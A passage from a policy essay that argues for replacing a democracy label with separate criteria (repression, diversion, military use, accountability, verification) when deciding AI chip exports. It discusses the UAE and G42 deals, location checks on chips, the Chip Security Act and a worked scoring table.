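The Gulf monarchies have nearly the opposite worry. They got their terms from one administration, largely through decisions that Congress did not have to approve, so a stronger Congress is a risk to them. Democratic staff in the Senate have already attributed the UAE's treatment to corruption, and G42's approval expires in April 2027, three months after the new majority takes over. A recovery of democracy in the United States could make it a less dependable supplier to Abu Dhabi even as it becomes more dependable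 for Brussels.

Neither group can count on US politics becoming stable. Levitsky and colleagues expect the United States to move back and forth between dysfunctional democracy and mild authoritarianism, depending on which party holds power. Kaufman (2026), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States in the Second Trump Presidency*, finds that opposition to Trump has grown but that the prospects for long-term recovery are limited. If they are right, a data centre built in 2026 could still be running after two or three changes in how its supplier is governed.

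### Still different from a one-party state

Supporters of democratic leadership in AI can reply that all of this is a matter of degree, while the United States and China differ in kind. Freedom House gives the United States 81 points and China 9. American voters have just taken both houses of Congress from the president's party, and American judges ruled against the government days before the vote. Chinese voters and judges have no such power. Levitsky and colleagues would largely agree, since they think American courts are more independent than those of any other competitive authoritarian regime.

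The reply refutes the claim that America's decline makes it no better than China. It is a good reason to want the United States, rather than China, to lead in AI.

If real elections are enough to keep the United States on the trusted side despite an uneven contest, the same should be true of Hungary, where voters removed Orbán, and India, where they took away Modi's majority. Yet V-Dem classes both as autocracies, so that argument gives less support to the regime label. A supplier could still distinguish the United States by its stronger courts and richer opposition, but it would then be comparing institutions, and the label would add little.

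Elections are also slow. Nearly two years passed between Trump's inauguration and the vote that gave Congress an opposition majority. A president can approve a large chip sale or cut off an ally's access to a model in a day. The next Congress can investigate such decisions, but by then it may be too late to reverse them.

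## Criteria that could replace or supplement the label

A supplier that wants to compare institutions instead of labels could start by keeping the democracy score and dropping the cut-off. For example, it could set each country's yearly allowance at 100,000 AI chips multiplied by the country's score on V-Dem's electoral index. Fiji would get 51,000 and Benin 49,000, whereas a strict democracy test would admit Fiji and exclude Benin. Hungary would get 42,000, India 38,000, the UAE 10,000 and Saudi Arabia 2,000. A revision of 0.01 to a country's score would change its allowance by only 1,000 chips.

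This removes the sharp cutoff but keeps the label's main defect. The score measures elections and political freedoms, which seem to have little to do with whether chips reach China. It also doesn't account for need, since India would get fewer chips than Hungary despite having about 150 times as many people.

### A separate test for each harm

Separate tests would let the supplier respond differently to each danger.

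To test for repression, a supplier would check whether the government jails its critics and whether its agencies have spied on them. If the government failed, the supplier would refuse to equip its security services but could still sell to its hospitals. To test for diversion, the supplier would check who owns its customers, what their rental contracts say, and the country's enforcement record. A failure on this test would count against sales to hospitals too, because a smuggler can resell a hospital's chips as easily as a ministry's.

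To test for military use, a supplier would assess how the armed forces, and any groups they support, behave in war. If their conduct fails the test, the supplier would exclude the defence ministry and its contractors. To test accountability, the supplier would assess whether a judge, legislator or journalist in the country could discover misuse and make someone answer for it. If nobody could, the supplier would have to check for misuse itself through inspections and usage logs. The accountability test probably deserves more weight than suppliers give it, because judicial independence predicted levels of repression unusually well in the research.

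### Approving firms, sites and kinds of access

Suppliers can apply most of these tests to a company instead of a country, as BIS has done with validated end users and its list of approved buyers in the UAE. The UAE rule will probably become the template for other Gulf states and strategic partners, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A new worldwide scheme looks unlikely for now. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer intends to replace the Diffusion Rule.

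Approving a site requires asking who owns the building, who owns the chips, and who runs them, because these may be three different companies. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* considers a case in which G42 owns the whole Abu Dhabi campus and American companies only have the right to rent their portions. Washington might then fear that a single national project would take over all the chips on the site. A supplier could reduce that risk by requiring American tenants to own their machines and run them in separate buildings.

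Some commentators have also proposed "data embassies", which would put data stored in the Gulf under American jurisdiction. This would help in a lawsuit but would not physically stop the host country's police from entering the data center.

The supplier can also match the kind of access to the buyer's record. A buyer with a poor record could still rent computing time for drug research from a company that can monitor and close the account. The supplier would require a better record for hosting chips, a still better one for owning them, and the best for holding model weights.

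### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant to detect diversion after a chip has left the factory. In a ping-based check, trusted servers send the chip a message and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, some 2,500 kilometres away, unless someone extracts its secret key and uses it to reply from a machine there.

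CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. The check also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company renting computing time in Malaysia.

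Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably a few per cent of the world's AI compute at most. According to Voltgrid News, only Nvidia's two newest chip families support attestation, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a location. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

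The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would save BIS from having to choose between imposing broad restrictions and accepting large-scale smuggling. This is a good argument where smugglers physically move the chips, but where chips are rented, officials would still have to find out who the customers are.

### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

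The Chip Security Act would make checks of some kind compulsory, but lawmakers have loosened it over time. An August 2025 text required chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export (House Rules Committee, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a newer version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). The vote came a week after prosecutors indicted the Supermicro co-founder (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

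That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The Supermicro case supports this, since the conspirators allegedly spent the night before an inspection moving serial-number stickers.

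Commerce would have a year after the law passed to require the basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. As Rehman reads the bill, stronger ones might not become compulsory for about four years. If the bill became law this month, the basic mechanisms would be due by late 2027 and the stronger ones perhaps not until late 2030. The bill would also require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or showed signs of tampering.

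The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

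These measures were close to becoming law on 5 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress was expected to release the text within days. A fourth bill has moved separately.

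- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.
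- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations, passed the Senate in May, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), and still needed the House at that point.

As reporters and sponsors describe them, none of the four bills depends on whether a buyer's country is a democracy. Nvidia, their main target, lobbied in 2025 to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill but now speaks of supporting limits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the board reinstated in late November, 11 days after he resigned, told senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

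### Human-rights review

The best-known human-rights test in export law is the European Union's rule on surveillance products that a buyer might use for repression. If a national authority warns an exporter about such a use, the exporter needs permission to sell. An exporter that finds such a use through its own checks must report it to the authority, which then decides whether to require permission.

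This procedure would seldom stop a sale of AI chips, because it applies to goods "specially designed" for covert surveillance, not general-purpose processors, and because the largest chip sellers are American.

American law is broader on paper. Since 2020 BIS has considered human rights when reviewing almost any export licence. Before that, it did so mainly for police equipment. But a review takes place only if the buyer needs a licence. Police in Hungary and India can usually buy AI chips without one, as can the Emirati armed forces, so no American official has to ask how they plan to use the chips.

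A better export rule for chips would depend on who uses them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a licence for sales to any police or intelligence agency outside a short list of countries where judges authorise surveillance, even if hospitals and companies in the same country needed none. The agency would have to name its uses, and the supplier could void the contract if it found others. Agencies could still lie about their uses or borrow another ministry's computers.

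### Approvals that expire

An approval that expires puts the burden on the buyer to justify renewal, whereas an official who wants to withdraw a permanent approval has to accuse a friendly government of something. G42's approval expires in April 2027, but BIS has not defined the main condition for renewing it. A useful renewal review would be based on questions that everyone knew in advance, such as whether inspectors got in, who rented the computing time, and whether the government has changed its surveillance law.

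### A worked example

The illustrative ratings below run from 0 (worst) to 4 (best) and draw on evidence published by early December 2026. Another reader of the same evidence could reasonably move most of them by a point. The fifth criterion, verification, is how well a supplier can check what happens to its chips.

| Criterion | Hungary | India | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
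| Accountability | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diversion | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Military use | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Verification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Hungary does well on the repression criterion because its new parliament has repealed some of Orbán's worst laws, but police still have their facial recognition powers. India leads on accountability because its Supreme Court has recently ruled against the government on important matters, while Fidesz chose many of the judges still on Hungary's Constitutional Court.

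The UAE ranks last on diversion because of the UN experts' evidence about arms for Sudan. India loses points for the companies that Washington accused of supplying Russia, and Hungary for its closeness to China under Orbán. Saudi Arabia has no well-known case, but few people there are free to report one. The military ratings reflect India's exchange of missile strikes with Pakistan in 2025 and the Saudi-led air campaign in Yemen, which the UAE joined and which killed thousands of civilians.

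The UAE scores highest on verification because G42 has built American monitoring into its data centres. Hungary and India score badly because Washington trusts them enough not to require licences, so it has no licence conditions to enforce.

Suppose a country needs a weighted average of 2.0 to buy chips in bulk.

| Weights | Hungary | India | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
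| 20% each | 2.60 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Hungary, India |
| Verification 40%, the rest 15% each | 2.20 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.25 | Hungary |
| Verification 60%, diversion 40% | 1.80 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.00 | UAE, Saudi Arabia |

An official who cared only about keeping chips from China might choose weights like those in the bottom row, which reverse the top row's result without changing any ratings. With equal weights, India is exactly at the cut-off, so losing one point on any criterion would exclude it. The cut-off problem therefore recurs, and a weighted average also lets a country offset jailing critics with good monitoring.

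Minimum scores for each kind of sale would avoid that trade-off. Before supplying a police force, a company might require a country to score at least 2 on repression and accountability. Hungary and India would pass, and the Gulf states would fail. For a large private data centre, it might require 2 on diversion and verification, and only Saudi Arabia would pass. This odd result comes partly from how little anyone knows about Saudi Arabia. A supplier should therefore be wary of a clean record in a closed country. Hungary and India could probably pass within months by accepting monitoring. Verification is the easiest rating to improve because a government can accept monitoring without changing how it rules.

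### Discretion, simplicity and control

The most serious objection to using many criteria is that they give officials more ways to favour friends and companies more to lobby about. The promise to review MGX's licence applications favourably illustrates the risk. It can even be unclear who is making the decisions. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its November remote-access rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen another body write a BIS rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies also have the money to lobby. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the senator's earlier bill.

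A democracy label does not remove this discretion, because somebody still chooses the index, the cut-off and the exceptions. But the objection is a good reason to use only a few criteria, fix the minimum scores in advance and publish each rating with its evidence. Outside review would help too. The 30-day window in the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress check some decisions, though it applies to licences, which the Emirati government no longer needs for chips.

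A simple label is also easier to defend in public. Voters can understand a refusal to sell advanced AI to dictators, but few will read a table of weighted criteria. A supplier loses this advantage once it makes an exception, and the Gulf deals are very large exceptions. It could keep some of the simplicity by treating the label as a warning and asking closed autocracies extra questions by default. A rule against equipping police forces that jail journalists is also easy to explain.

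Country rules can also be hard to defend, particularly to the people they affect. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that he supports the November rule's aim but worries about "vilifying an entire region". His company's vetted customers now face another layer of compliance.

Firm-level approval has a weakness where the ruler controls the firm. If a G42 compliance officer discovered that Emirati intelligence was misusing the company's chips, the complaint would eventually reach Sheikh Tahnoun, who is G42's chairman and the national security adviser. BIS should judge such a company by its own record and the state's, and require an independent operator to run the machines.

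The last objection is that chips are hard to recall once installed. Just Security points out that if a deal goes wrong, Washington could withdraw or limit licences, while a Gulf government could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Washington's position weakens with every delivery, so smaller batches are safer. If a supplier ships 25,000 chips every six months and discovers a violation after the second batch, the buyer keeps 50,000 chips but cannot get the next 50,000. Had the supplier shipped all 100,000 at once, it could have withheld only repairs and future models. That threat still has some force because chips age quickly, but a buyer that already has a model's weights can keep using them without another delivery.

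### Which criteria would have changed a decision

Hungary's purchase of Pegasus is the clearest case for an accountability test. A minister could approve surveillance there without a judge, so an exporter that required a judge's approval for each target would have refused the sale, even if it still considered Hungary a democracy.

Attestation might have exposed the alleged Supermicro scheme, because it relies on a key inside the chip, which can't be moved with a hair dryer as a sticker can. It would have done little about Megaspeed if the chips stayed in Malaysia, but checking who owned the company and who was paying for its capacity would have raised questions much sooner.

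A repression test would have changed part of the July 2026 rule for the UAE. The eight American companies could have kept their exemption, but the armed forces and intelligence services would have had to apply for licences. Counting Sudan as a case of diversion would have supported the same result. The criteria would probably not have changed the 2025 approval of 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, since those licences already came with security conditions.

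No American chip decision about India would clearly have been different, except that Indian police might have needed a licence. The January 2026 decision to consider sales of the H200 to China supports the label better. A strict democracy test would have ruled out those sales, but so would a serious test for military use.
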